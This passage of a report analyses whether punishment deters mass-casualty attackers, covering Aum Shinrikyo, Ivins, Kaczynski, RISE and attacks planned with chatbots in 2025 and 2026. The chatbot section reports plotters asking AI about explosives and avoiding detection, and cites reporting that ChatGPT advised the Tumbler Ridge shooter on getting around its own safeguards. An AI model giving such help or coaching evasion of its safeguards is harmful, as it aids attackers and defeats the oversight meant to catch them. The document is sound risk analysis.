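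Not all of Asahara's followers shared his indifference to consequences. One of Sakamoto's killers fled with about $1.5 million of the group's money, then bargained for a share of it in return for his silence. Nakagawa was so distressed after the murders that Asahara locked him in a tiny cell for a month, with videos of sermons playing day and night. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who first made the sarin, says he thought it was for the group's defence and that he could not refuse orders from people who outranked him. Convicted men have good reason to play down their guilt, though Danzig and colleagues found these witnesses fairly frank about it.

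If the stories are broadly true, these men could feel fear, but they had more reason to fear Aum than the police. The group tortured people who disobeyed and killed some of them. A follower who considered refusing an order faced swift and quite likely punishment, whereas the police had not charged anybody in the group with murder.

### Did the leaders have much to fear from the police?

A second reading is that Japan never really tried deterrence, because the risk of getting caught seemed so small. The group killed four people in 1989, left a badge at the scene, and then went more than five years without a murder charge. Bleek thinks this lack of consequences emboldened the leaders, and a firm response to their early crimes might have made the later ones less likely. Making nerve agents carried no legal risk, except that it might expose other crimes.

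This explanation is compatible with the group's wish for catastrophe. In the invented figures used earlier, a 30 percent chance of prison is just enough to deter an apocalyptic attacker who expects to live. If he thinks the chance is only 5 percent, the expected punishment falls from 12 to 2 and he attacks, though his beliefs and the law are the same. Danzig and colleagues could not say whether the leaders ignored the risk because the police were so passive, or because of their own recklessness or faith.

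It would be wrong, though, to conclude that the leaders felt safe. They repeatedly changed their behaviour because they feared exposure.

| Date | What alarmed the leaders | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | A member who knew about a concealed death wanted to leave | Killed him |
| November 1989 | Sakamoto threatened to publicise what he knew | Killed him and his family |
| October 1990 | Police arrested three leaders for land fraud | Dismantled the weapons site |
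| Summer 1993 | Police came about a smell | Moved the work to the countryside |
| January 1995 | A newspaper reported traces of sarin | Destroyed the stock and hid equipment |
| March 1995 | The police were about to raid | Attacked the subway |

None of these alarms made the group give up its weapons for good. The leaders killed individuals who threatened to expose them, but when the threat came from the police, they hid the evidence or paused, as long as they thought they had time. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig calling paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes. The 1990 arrests disrupted Aum's programme for perhaps a year or more, even though the police did not know it existed. This disruption was largely luck, because the leaders had greatly overestimated what the police knew.

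Aum's leaders knew that Japan had severe penalties, but they had little reason to expect the police to catch them. The case is therefore weak evidence that apocalyptic believers cannot be deterred, and better evidence that a death penalty deters little when arrest seems unlikely.

### Did the coming raid cause the attack?

The third reading, that enforcement backfired, best explains the date of the attack. On 17 March the police effectively settled on a raid. The next day the cult's leaders planned the attack, and they aimed it at the subway stations around police headquarters. Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara also hoped to fulfil his prophecy and open the way to seizing power. But he had had these motives for years, and only the planned raid explains why he acted that week.

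A small change to the economic model shows why an imminent arrest can have this effect. Let p₁ be the chance of punishment if a person attacks, and p₀ the chance if he does not. He then attacks if

qV − (p₁ − p₀)S > c

where qV is still the expected gain, S the severity of punishment and c the burden of trying. For someone who has committed no crime, p₀ is roughly zero and this is the formula used earlier. But the leaders of Aum were already guilty of murders that carried the death penalty. Once they expected a raid to expose them, p₀ was about as high as p₁, and the threat of punishment gave them little reason to hold back.

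The threat of punishment could even encourage an attack if the attack might delay the raid. Suppose the leaders saw a 90 percent chance of punishment if they waited and an 80 percent chance if they attacked. If S, the severity of punishment, is 40, fear of punishment adds 4 to the appeal of attacking. These numbers are invented, but the leaders do seem to have hoped to throw the police into confusion.

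The same pressure made the attack much weaker. The newspaper report had led the group to destroy its stock in January, so its chemists had to make a new, less pure batch in a hurry. Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have killed more people if the group had kept its purer sarin or found a more effective way to spread the new batch. Nakagawa believed Aum would have achieved mass production within a few years. If he was right, leaving the group alone would probably have led to a worse attack later.

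The police's main mistake was therefore to raid too late and give the leaders too much warning. By the time of the subway attack, the police had had the soil result for four months, and the leaders had known about it for eleven weeks. In the interviews, Kakimi said the police could have searched before completing their investigations, and he feels responsible for the indecision. An earlier raid would have sent officers into buildings that still held a full stock of nerve agent, but the leaders would have had less time to use it.

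### Aum in writing on AI risk

Aum appears often in work on the dangers of AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, opens its chapter on malicious use with the subway attack. It attributes the attack to a wish to bring about the end of the world, and argues that AI could be a formidable tool for people with such intentions. Kallenborn and Ackerman begin with Aum, which they describe as a group that sought to destroy civilisation, and they count superintelligence among the weapons that terrorists might one day use.

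The facts support the point that an organised group with money and scientists can want mass death and work towards it for years. They also support Nielsen's description of Aum's members as people who expected to survive as a small elect. But the wish to end the world does not fully explain the subway attack, because it leaves out the planned police raid. The police could have acted, since they had evidence of sarin in November and a plan to search, but a reader who knows only the apocalyptic motive might miss this.

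Whether AI would have made Aum more dangerous depends on why its biological programme failed. Danzig and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a lack of hands-on skill. The man in charge had studied viruses but was trying to grow bacteria, and secrecy prevented him from asking outsiders for help. When a weapon did not work, he blamed the sprayer while others blamed the microbe, and nobody could get an independent opinion. A capable AI model could have given them one without the risk of making an outsider suspicious. This is a serious concern, much more so with today's models than with those of 2023.

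Some of Aum's other problems had less to do with knowledge. Asahara set impossible deadlines, changed his mind on a whim and promoted people for their devotion. Followers built their own equipment when they could have bought better, and it leaked, clogged and caught fire. An AI adviser might have recommended better equipment, but Asahara seems unlikely to have taken advice he did not like. The group had around 10,000 members in Japan and, by one United Nations estimate, spent about $30 million on its sarin factory alone. The factory never produced finished sarin, and the sarin Aum used came from small laboratories.

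According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists responded to the Aum case by predicting a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared had happened by the time of the review, some 25 years later. AI may be changing the conditions that made those predictions wrong, but the lack of imitators suggests that groups with both Aum's aims and its resources are rare. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged in 2023 that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

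The comparison between Aum and AI misusers is weakest for lone actors. Police noticed Aum because its neighbours smelled fumes, its front companies bought chemicals, parents complained and a follower informed on it. A person working alone with an AI system would probably give far fewer such signs.

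## Case histories of lone attackers and small groups before AI

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and thousands of members. Most people who have wanted to kill large numbers of people had far less, perhaps a cabin, a few friends or a job in somebody else's laboratory. Few of them made much progress, but investigators have reconstructed some of their lives in enough detail to show how the fear of capture affected them. Their motives partly determined whether it could affect them at all.

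### Three reasons to end humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Bostrom, expect a large enough population to contain a few people who want to exterminate humanity because of depression, trauma, delusions or a private belief system. They take some comfort in how difficult this would be, especially since it is much harder for one person than for several. A group usually needs a shared belief, and few ideologies call for the end of the world, but Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three that could.

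Cathartic utopianism is the belief that the present corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Many adherents expect a chosen few to survive, and prison would deprive them of their place in the new world. Others expect everyone to die and some immortal part of them to live on, so a court can take little from them. One example is the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an American far-right Christian group that had stored a large quantity of cyanide. When the FBI surrounded its compound in 1985, its members surrendered within days. Another is the UFO sect Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997 and harmed nobody else.

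Extreme environmentalists want humanity, or at least civilisation, to disappear so that the rest of nature can flourish. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* published an item calling for research into a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button would kill millions of people. If he meant it, the threat of punishment would not have deterred him, but he is not known to have attacked anyone, and he died in 2020 at 87. An environmentalist who hopes to live in the wilderness after civilisation collapses has more to lose from punishment, because prison would prevent that life.

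Strong negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering is all that matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it seems to approve of a "benevolent world-exploder" who ends all suffering by ending all life. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted this view, though the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 held related beliefs. A consistent believer would give his own years in prison almost no weight compared with everyone else's suffering. But he should be unusually afraid of failure, because an attack that maimed thousands without killing everyone would add to the suffering he wants to end.

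In the economic model described earlier, an attacker who valued success at 1,000 went ahead unless his chance of success was below one in 500. If he also counts a failed attack as a loss of 20, he goes ahead only if his chance is at least about one in 46. Measures that make failure likely could therefore deter him more easily than other omnicidal attackers, provided he really follows his philosophy.

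Attackers with the same motive can have different goals. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, noted that researchers had rarely discussed the people who might cause a global catastrophe. Torres proposed a framework for studying them in 2018 and later revised it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates motives from four possible goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. An attacker could survive the first three and still have a future to lose to prison, but human extinction would include the attacker's own death.

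Kallenborn and Ackerman think success is very unlikely for now, whatever the goal, because it would probably take far more expertise and resources than even a state-sponsored terrorist group has.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who sued the government and later received a $5.8 million settlement. The FBI then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court has tested the case against him.

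The scientific part of that case is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Its researchers found four genetic mutations in the spores from the letters and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced them to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that these results were consistent with the spores coming from the flask but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch. Even proof of a match would not have identified the sender, since more than 100 people could have had access to the flask's contents. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

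If the FBI was right about Ivins, he presumably expected to live and carry on with his work. Prosecutors believed he wanted to rescue a troubled vaccine programme by frightening the country about anthrax. The first letters told readers to take penicillin and the later ones named the powder as anthrax, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would hardly do. On this account, a threat to his career led Ivins to break the law, although a career usually gives a scientist a strong reason to obey it.

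If Ivins sent the letters, he also tried to avoid capture. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, at least three hours' drive from Ivins's home, and put a false return address on the letters to the senators. The FBI also accused Ivins of giving investigators a misleading sample from his flask in 2002. Nobody stopped the sender, who is not known to have posted any letters after October 2001, and Ivins went on working at the laboratory for years.

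By July 2008 Ivins expected to face capital charges. According to the counsellor who led his therapy group, he told its members that he planned to kill his colleagues and die in the process. She alerted the authorities and he went to a psychiatric hospital, but he took a fatal overdose within days of his release. If her account is accurate, Ivins, like Aum's leaders before the police raid, expected the heaviest punishment whatever he did next, so the threat of it gave him no reason to hold back.

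*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) describes another suspect who killed himself before trial. In 1993, Canadian customs officers found 130 grams of a powder containing the poison ricin on Thomas Lavy, an electrician. American agents arrested him in December 1995, and he killed himself in jail three days later, apparently in despair at the prospect of a life sentence. The government had presented no evidence that he meant to harm anyone with the ricin.

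### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) lists computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives among his targets. Kallenborn and Ackerman place him among the extreme environmentalists who would be happy to destroy civilisation and send humanity back to the Stone Age. But in his private journals, he wrote that his motive was personal revenge.

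Kaczynski considered dying in an attack and decided against it. Sally Johnson, a psychiatrist who examined him for the court in 1998, quoted his account of a crisis he had as a graduate student. He first thought of killing somebody he hated and then himself before the police could reach him, because he preferred death to long imprisonment. Then he began to feel hopeful about his life, and resolved to avoid detection so that he could kill again. He feared prison before he had hurt anyone, but the fear only changed how he planned to kill.

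Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, lived alone in a cabin in Montana, travelled long distances to post his bombs and planted false clues in them. In February 1987 a witness saw him leave a bomb outside a computer shop in Salt Lake City, and the police published a sketch. He did not attack again for six years. At his previous rate of 12 bombs in about nine years, he would have sent about eight in that time. The sighting may have frightened him, and if so, the higher risk of capture may have saved several lives. But he had already paused for almost three years without any such scare, and he spent part of the longer gap designing deadlier bombs, two of which killed people in 1994 and 1995.

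Kaczynski's wish for readers led to his capture. In 1995 he offered to stop trying to kill people if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* printed it that September. His brother David, whose wife had been the first to suspect Kaczynski, recognised the ideas and some of the phrases and went to the FBI. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996 and found a finished bomb in his cabin. He could bargain because he wanted something a newspaper could give him, which may not be true of an omnicidal attacker.

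David Kaczynski has said he feared that turning in his brother Ted would lead to Ted's execution. Prosecutors did seek the death penalty before accepting a guilty plea and a life sentence. A very severe punishment can therefore discourage the people who know an attacker best from reporting him.

### RISE

Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, were students in Chicago when they started RISE in late 1971. According to a case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), Schwandner argued in a six-page manifesto that humanity was destroying the planet and that everyone should die except a small group who would live in harmony with nature. He had eight couples in mind for this group.

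The state prosecutor called it a plan for a new master race, which doesn't fit the manifesto very well. In both accounts, the members expected to survive. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Poison plot alleged*, the prosecutor said they would be inoculated against the diseases they meant to spread.

Pera grew bacteria at his college and at a hospital where he volunteered. Hospital staff noticed cultures unrelated to their research, destroyed them and threw him out, but the plot continued. Carus recounts that it ended after two recruits went to the police on 16 January 1972. Each had received two injections against typhoid and was due a third. The police put a heavy guard on the city's main water plants and arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later. The police believed the pair were within days of putting typhoid bacteria in the water.

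The attack would probably have failed anyway. World's Water's *Attempt to poison Chicago’s waters* mentions experts who thought that chlorination made illness unlikely. (The entry calls the group the Order of the Rising Sun, but it seems to describe the same arrests.)

There is little sign that fear of the police had restrained the two founders. In the five months before his final arrest, officers had arrested Schwandner three times for other offences, most recently for burglary, just five days before. Once they faced trial, though, both men plainly wanted to avoid prison, and they skipped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera returned in late 1974, gave himself up and was sentenced to five years' probation. The Cubans imprisoned Schwandner. *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) reports a claim by six expelled hijackers that he was beaten to death there in 1974, though accounts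 of his death conflict.

### Careful attackers and alarmed recruits

Fear of capture made Kaczynski careful but did not stop him, and the same is true of Ivins if he sent the letters. In the economic model used so far, the police determine the chance of punishment, but an attacker can lower it himself. The man in the earlier example who expects to live does not attack, because his expected gain is 8 and his expected punishment, from a 30 percent chance of prison, is 12. Suppose that precautions raise the burden of trying from 2 to 3 but cut the chance of prison to 5 percent. His expected punishment falls to 2, so he attacks, because the punishment and burden now total 5, which is less than his expected gain.

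Precautions also take time and rule out some methods, so fear of being caught can limit the harm an attacker does even when it does not stop him. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. Carus reports that they had rejected the bacterium that causes typhoid, mainly because they thought an outbreak would attract too much attention. Their fear of discovery may have saved lives. The milder germ suited them because they only wanted to make people ill, but it would not have served an attacker who wanted mass death.

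Investigators learned what the Rajneeshees had done only after the group fell apart and former members talked. A single member can expose a whole group, so the risk of exposure grows with the group's size. If each member independently had a 10 percent chance of going to the police, a group of eight, about the size of RISE, would have a 57 percent chance of exposure. With the 16 members Schwandner wanted, the chance would be 81 percent.

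It is less clear what RISE's informers feared, because Carus writes only that the plan apparently alarmed them. The plan would have spared them, so they probably weren't mainly afraid of dying. If they feared prison, then the threat of punishment stopped RISE by leading recruits to inform, although it had not deterred the leaders. If the plan simply horrified them, heavier sentences would not produce more informers. David Kaczynski had taken no part in his brother's crimes and faced no punishment, so deterrence does not explain his decision to turn him in.

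RISE needed its recruits to repopulate the Earth. Pera grew the bacteria, so it did not need them for the technical work. An AI system could replace a laboratory assistant, but it could not replace people recruited to be survivors. Unlike an attacker who wants no survivors, one who wants a chosen few to survive has to tell at least some of them about the plan.

### How often lone actors have sought unconventional weapons

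Carus looked for every publicly reported case since 1900 in which a person or group used, acquired, threatened to use or showed interest in biological agents. He confirmed 180 cases that did not involve governments. He counted perpetrators as terrorists if they had a political, religious or other ideological aim, and as criminals if they wanted something like money or revenge.

| Number of perpetrators | Terrorist | Criminal | Uncertain | Total |
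|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 37 | 6 | 43 |
| Two to four | 5 | 12 | 2 | 19 |
| Five or more | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown | 19 | 7 | 89 | 115 |

Of the 43 people who acted alone, 19 obtained an agent and 12 used it. None of the 43 was clearly a terrorist, and most had private aims such as murdering a relative or extorting money. All three of the larger groups tried to use their agents.

Training seems to have made a large difference. In the 36 cases where the perpetrators had no known scientific or medical expertise, they obtained an agent in only six and used it in one, when a prisoner injected a guard with HIV-infected blood. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, AI that supplies the knowledge could raise these proportions, though the perpetrators in some of the 36 cases may never have seriously tried.

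Ackerman and Pinson's *An Army of One* (2014) found that, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a whole, lone actors and small independent cells had carried out cruder, smaller and less frequent plots than formal terrorist organisations. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* gives the team's figures for 458 events between 1990 and 2011, in which lone actors and independent cells made up 14 percent of the perpetrators. They carried out all the radiological attacks but never used a nuclear weapon.

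About 51 percent of the events involving lone actors and cells ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for formal organisations. Lone actors may be harder to stop, or the police may hear about an organisation's early plans but never learn of a loner who gives up. The figure for organisations is also hard to interpret because START (2025) warns that researchers have confused insurgents' use of such weapons with terrorism.

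Lone actors also seem to match their ambitions to their abilities, according to Ackerman and Pinson. That is reassuring only while their abilities stay low. A person who sends a crude poison through the post may want nothing more, or may have settled for what he could make. If he settled, a more capable AI system could expand his plans and improve his chance of carrying them out.

### Cases that never became known

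All this evidence comes from a few discovered cases. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* counts only six commonly cited incidents of bioterrorism. Ivins, Kaczynski and the founders of RISE are also a poor sample of people who want to end humanity. Only the RISE founders clearly had that aim, and none of these men is known to have carried out an attack in which he expected to die.

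The pattern also depends on which cases come to light. Like the databases of attackers, case histories leave out people who gave up for fear of prison, so they overstate how often deterrence fails. Groups that nobody betrayed may be missing too, which would make informers look more reliable than they are. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may mislead, because a successful attacker might not resemble the people who failed. The philosopher Simon Knutsson similarly objected that Torres's list of people who voiced omnicidal urges leaves out anyone who kept quiet about them.

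If an attacker is careful enough, the attack may not even be recognised as a crime. Health officials investigated the Oregon salmonella outbreak intensively but did not identify its cause. In a report, a state official blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers and dismissed the idea of deliberate contamination. It took about a year for the police to obtain credible evidence that the contamination was deliberate.

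## Attacks planned with AI chatbots since 2025

Unlike the Rajneeshees, someone who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot may leave plenty of evidence, because the chatbot's operator can keep a dated record of every question. Since the start of 2025, investigators in several countries have found that attackers consulted chatbots while preparing. None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe, but they are early evidence of who uses AI in this way and whether punishment could have stopped them.

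At least one case came before 2025. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, he thought he would be reunited with Sarai in the afterlife. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote that he knew of no other case anywhere in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. According to Computer Weekly, he said the lack of such attacks might mean the issue was "overblown".

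Hall's position was reasonable at the time, but GNET now describes a growing list of confirmed cases, including a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a bombing in Palm Springs, California.

### Counting the cases

Published counts vary considerably, mainly because researchers include different things. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, covers only terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI helped with the attack itself. It excludes the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. It refers to "at least eleven" such plots and then analyses twelve.

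*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that counters terrorism online, reports a much larger figure of more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 different AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The list covers any region and includes mass violence as well as terrorism, so it can include a school shooter without a political cause. The figures date from July 2026. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report from November, repeats them and so may omit cases from the months in between.

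*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a notable rise in 2025 in plots and attacks in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for operational planning. It draws on Broekaert and Webber's database for the publication Militant Wire. The plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of their planned attacks, and to refine their tactics through follow-up questions.

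The 70 deaths occurred in attacks whose planners used AI, but nobody has shown that the people killed would be alive if the attackers had not had a chatbot. The attacks in Delhi and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, both described below, probably account for between a quarter and a third of the deaths.

A rising count also doesn't prove that AI is causing more attacks. Suppose police in some region discover 100 plots every year, and chatbots don't affect how many people plot or how well they do it. If 5 of the plots involve a chatbot in the first year and 40 do in the second, the number of AI-assisted plots rises eightfold while the total stays the same. Chatbots have become so common that their wider use must explain part of the actual increase. To find out whether AI had made things worse, researchers would need to know whether the total number of plots had risen, or whether plotters with AI succeeded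 more often or killed more people than similar plotters without it.

The counts could also be too low. Police do not always publish what they find on a suspect's phone. And Tech Against Terrorism points out that terrorists can take a freely available model, remove its safety features and run it offline, where no company can see what they ask.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself just before the explosion. The blast injured seven people, and nobody else died.

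The local police announced within a week that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, he sought guidance on explosives and tactics. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

Livelsberger meant to die, but he does not seem to have wanted many other people to die with him. In notes on his phone, he called the explosion a "wake-up call" and denied that it was a terrorist attack. He also wrote about comrades he had lost and lives he had taken, and the FBI thought the case looked like the suicide of a troubled veteran. In this report's terms, he was a suicidal attacker but not an apocalyptic or omnicidal one.

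Investigators found no accomplice. An army veteran later released an email that Livelsberger had apparently sent him the day before the attack. The email mentioned a vehicle bomb, which is a form of leakage, but it left very little time for anyone to act.

A threat of punishment would probably have added little deterrence, since he already had a career, a family and a good military record to lose, and he gave them all up. He also had years of military training, so the chatbot may only have saved him some time in getting information he could have found elsewhere.

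### The Palm Springs bombing

Of the known cases of this kind, the Palm Springs bombing involved beliefs closest to a wish to end human life. On 17 May 2025, a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in the city, killing the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. The clinic had no patients that day, and its stored embryos survived. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism.

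In a recording that he apparently made to explain the attack, Bartkus said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had got his consent to bring him into the world. He called himself a pro-mortalist, someone who believes it is better for people to die than to go on living. Pro-mortalism is related to antinatalism but more extreme. Antinatalists believe it is wrong to have children, either because life contains too much suffering or because nobody can consent to being born. They are mostly peaceful, and many reject pro-mortalism.

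Bartkus's reasoning was close to that of the "benevolent world-exploder", but his attack did not resemble an attempt to kill everybody. Someone who only wanted to kill as many people as possible would probably have looked for a crowd. A fertility clinic makes more sense as a target for someone who wants to prevent births or publicize the idea that people should not be born.

Bartkus may never have wanted to do more than he did. He may also have wanted to end all human life and chosen something he could carry out, as Ackerman and Pinson suspect lone actors tend to do. The difference matters for AI risk because a more capable AI system would make only the second kind of man more ambitious. The evidence does not settle which he was. His beliefs could justify killing everyone, but many people would never act on the full consequences of their beliefs.

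His writings suggest that he wanted to die, although they do not prove that he meant the bomb to kill him. Either way, he had little reason to fear prison. Pro-mortalism also weakens the threat of punishment, since someone who regards his own life as a harm has little to lose from life in prison or execution.

In June 2025, federal agents arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, for allegedly helping Bartkus. Authorities said the two men had met in online antinatalist forums and that Park had shipped Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical used to make explosives. Prosecutors said Park had stayed at Bartkus's home for two weeks from late January, and that the two had experimented with explosives in the garage. Park died in a Los Angeles jail three weeks after his arrest, so no court tested these allegations.

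According to the same court filing, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about making powerful explosions three days before Park arrived. The answers may have helped him, but he also had a partner who, unlike a chatbot, could post him materials, including the chemical, and work beside him.

His writings mention the recent death of a close friend, but she died in April, about three months after he began his research and experiments. Grief therefore cannot explain why he started, though it may have affected when he attacked. An intervention aimed at a passing suicidal crisis might have come too late or addressed the wrong problem, whereas someone who noticed the chemical orders in the winter would have had months to act.

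Park flew to Poland four days after the bombing, which suggests that he could fear punishment. Poland later sent him back. If he was running from the police, the threat of prison failed because he thought nobody would trace the shipments or did not think about it until too late. In the economic model, this is a problem of certainty. A higher perceived chance of arrest might have stopped Park, though it could not have stopped Bartkus, and the bomb would have been harder to make without Park's chemical.

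### The Red Fort blast in Delhi

On the evening of 10 November 2025, a car exploded in traffic near the Red Fort in Delhi. Early reports gave eight or nine deaths. Later counts range from about 10 to 15, depending on their date and on whether they include the driver. Indian investigators identified the driver as Umar un Nabi, a doctor at a university near the capital.

Unlike the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers, Nabi belonged to an organised group. The police accused several other doctors and a cleric of taking part, and other people of helping with vehicles and equipment. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the group was aligned with al-Qaida and had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

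The group seems to have wanted to kill many people, but for a cause that needs living supporters, so nothing suggests that it wanted to kill everyone. Nabi had accepted death in principle, since a video that surfaced after the blast shows him defending suicide bombing as martyrdom. It is less clear that he meant to die that evening.

In the weeks before the explosion, an investigation into threatening posters in Kashmir led police to members of the group, and shortly before it they seized almost three tonnes of explosives and bomb-making material near Delhi. Nabi was still at large. Some Indian officials suspected that he had panicked, or that the bomb had gone off before he intended.

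If they are right, the case resembles the Tokyo subway attack, because Nabi had little to gain by waiting. As in Tokyo, the police had also made the attack much weaker, because Nabi had lost most of his group's explosives and several accomplices. The raids may have brought the bombing forward, but they very probably prevented a worse attack.

His accomplices are also the clearest example of people whom punishment could still affect. Several were doctors with careers and families. They were alive when the police found them, and they faced long prison terms or death. If the charges are true, the prospect of losing so much had not kept them out of the plot. They may have expected their respectable jobs to protect them from suspicion, which would have made punishment seem unlikely.

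### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, was different because an AI company had noticed the attacker eight months earlier. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to her former school, where she killed five children and a member of staff, fired at the police, and shot herself. Eight victims died, but some reports give nine deaths because they include the attacker. Early reports gave even higher numbers because officials wrongly believed that a wounded child had died.

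She plainly wanted to kill many people, but the police did not identify a clear motive, and there is no sign that she hoped to end humanity. It is also unclear when she decided to die. Soon after the attack, investigators said they had found no note, and she may have decided only when officers reached the school.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, described what the company knew in a letter to a Canadian minister. O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

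The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026) reports that the posts included scenarios of gun violence and that some employees had considered alerting the authorities. About a dozen employees reportedly took part in the discussion.

Closing the account was a form of denial, but it did not keep the attacker out for long. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. The magazine *Mother Jones* found that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). It also reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

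O'Leary says that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a method and a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account to the police. The old rule covered only imminent attacks, so it excluded anyone who was still months away from one, when the police have the most time to intervene.

The government of British Columbia argues in court that a report to police would have prevented the shooting. It is suing OpenAI for damages and for changes to the company's safety practices (International Business Times UK, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI, Claims It Failed to Alert Police*, 2026), and victims' families have brought similar cases. No court has decided whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

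A report might have helped. The police had already answered several calls about the attacker's mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns from the home. They later returned the guns to their lawful owner; according to a relative, this was about a month before the shooting. If that date is right, a warning in June would have reached the police long before they decided whether to return the guns.

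On the other hand, the police already had much worrying information without OpenAI's help, and it had not been enough. OpenAI's reviewers, without the benefit of hindsight, had to pick out one flagged account from those of hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or say alarming things they do not mean. The case has nonetheless become the main example in arguments for a legal duty to alert the police.

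The police at first believed that the attacker had acted alone. In October 2026, American agents arrested a 30-year-old man in Washington state, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring with her. They say he was in contact with her just after the killings at her home and explained how to start the family car, because she did not know how to drive. He has not been convicted. If the accusation is true, he knew what was happening, was in no danger, and could have called the police.

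### Where punishment could still have mattered

The attackers died in all four cases, so no court could punish them. But in three of the cases the authorities accused somebody else, whom they found alive.

| Attack | Deaths apart from the attacker | Did the attacker mean to die? | Apparent aim | Where punishment could still have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | None | Yes | A public spectacle | Nowhere obvious, as he had no known accomplice |
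| Palm Springs, May 2025 | None | Probably | To destroy a fertility clinic, from a belief that life is a harm | The man accused of supplying the chemical |
| Delhi, November 2025 | About 10 to 15 | In principle, though perhaps not that day | Many deaths for a political and religious cause | The accused doctors, cleric and helpers |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | Unclear until the end | Many deaths, for reasons that remain unclear | The man accused of helping from the United States |

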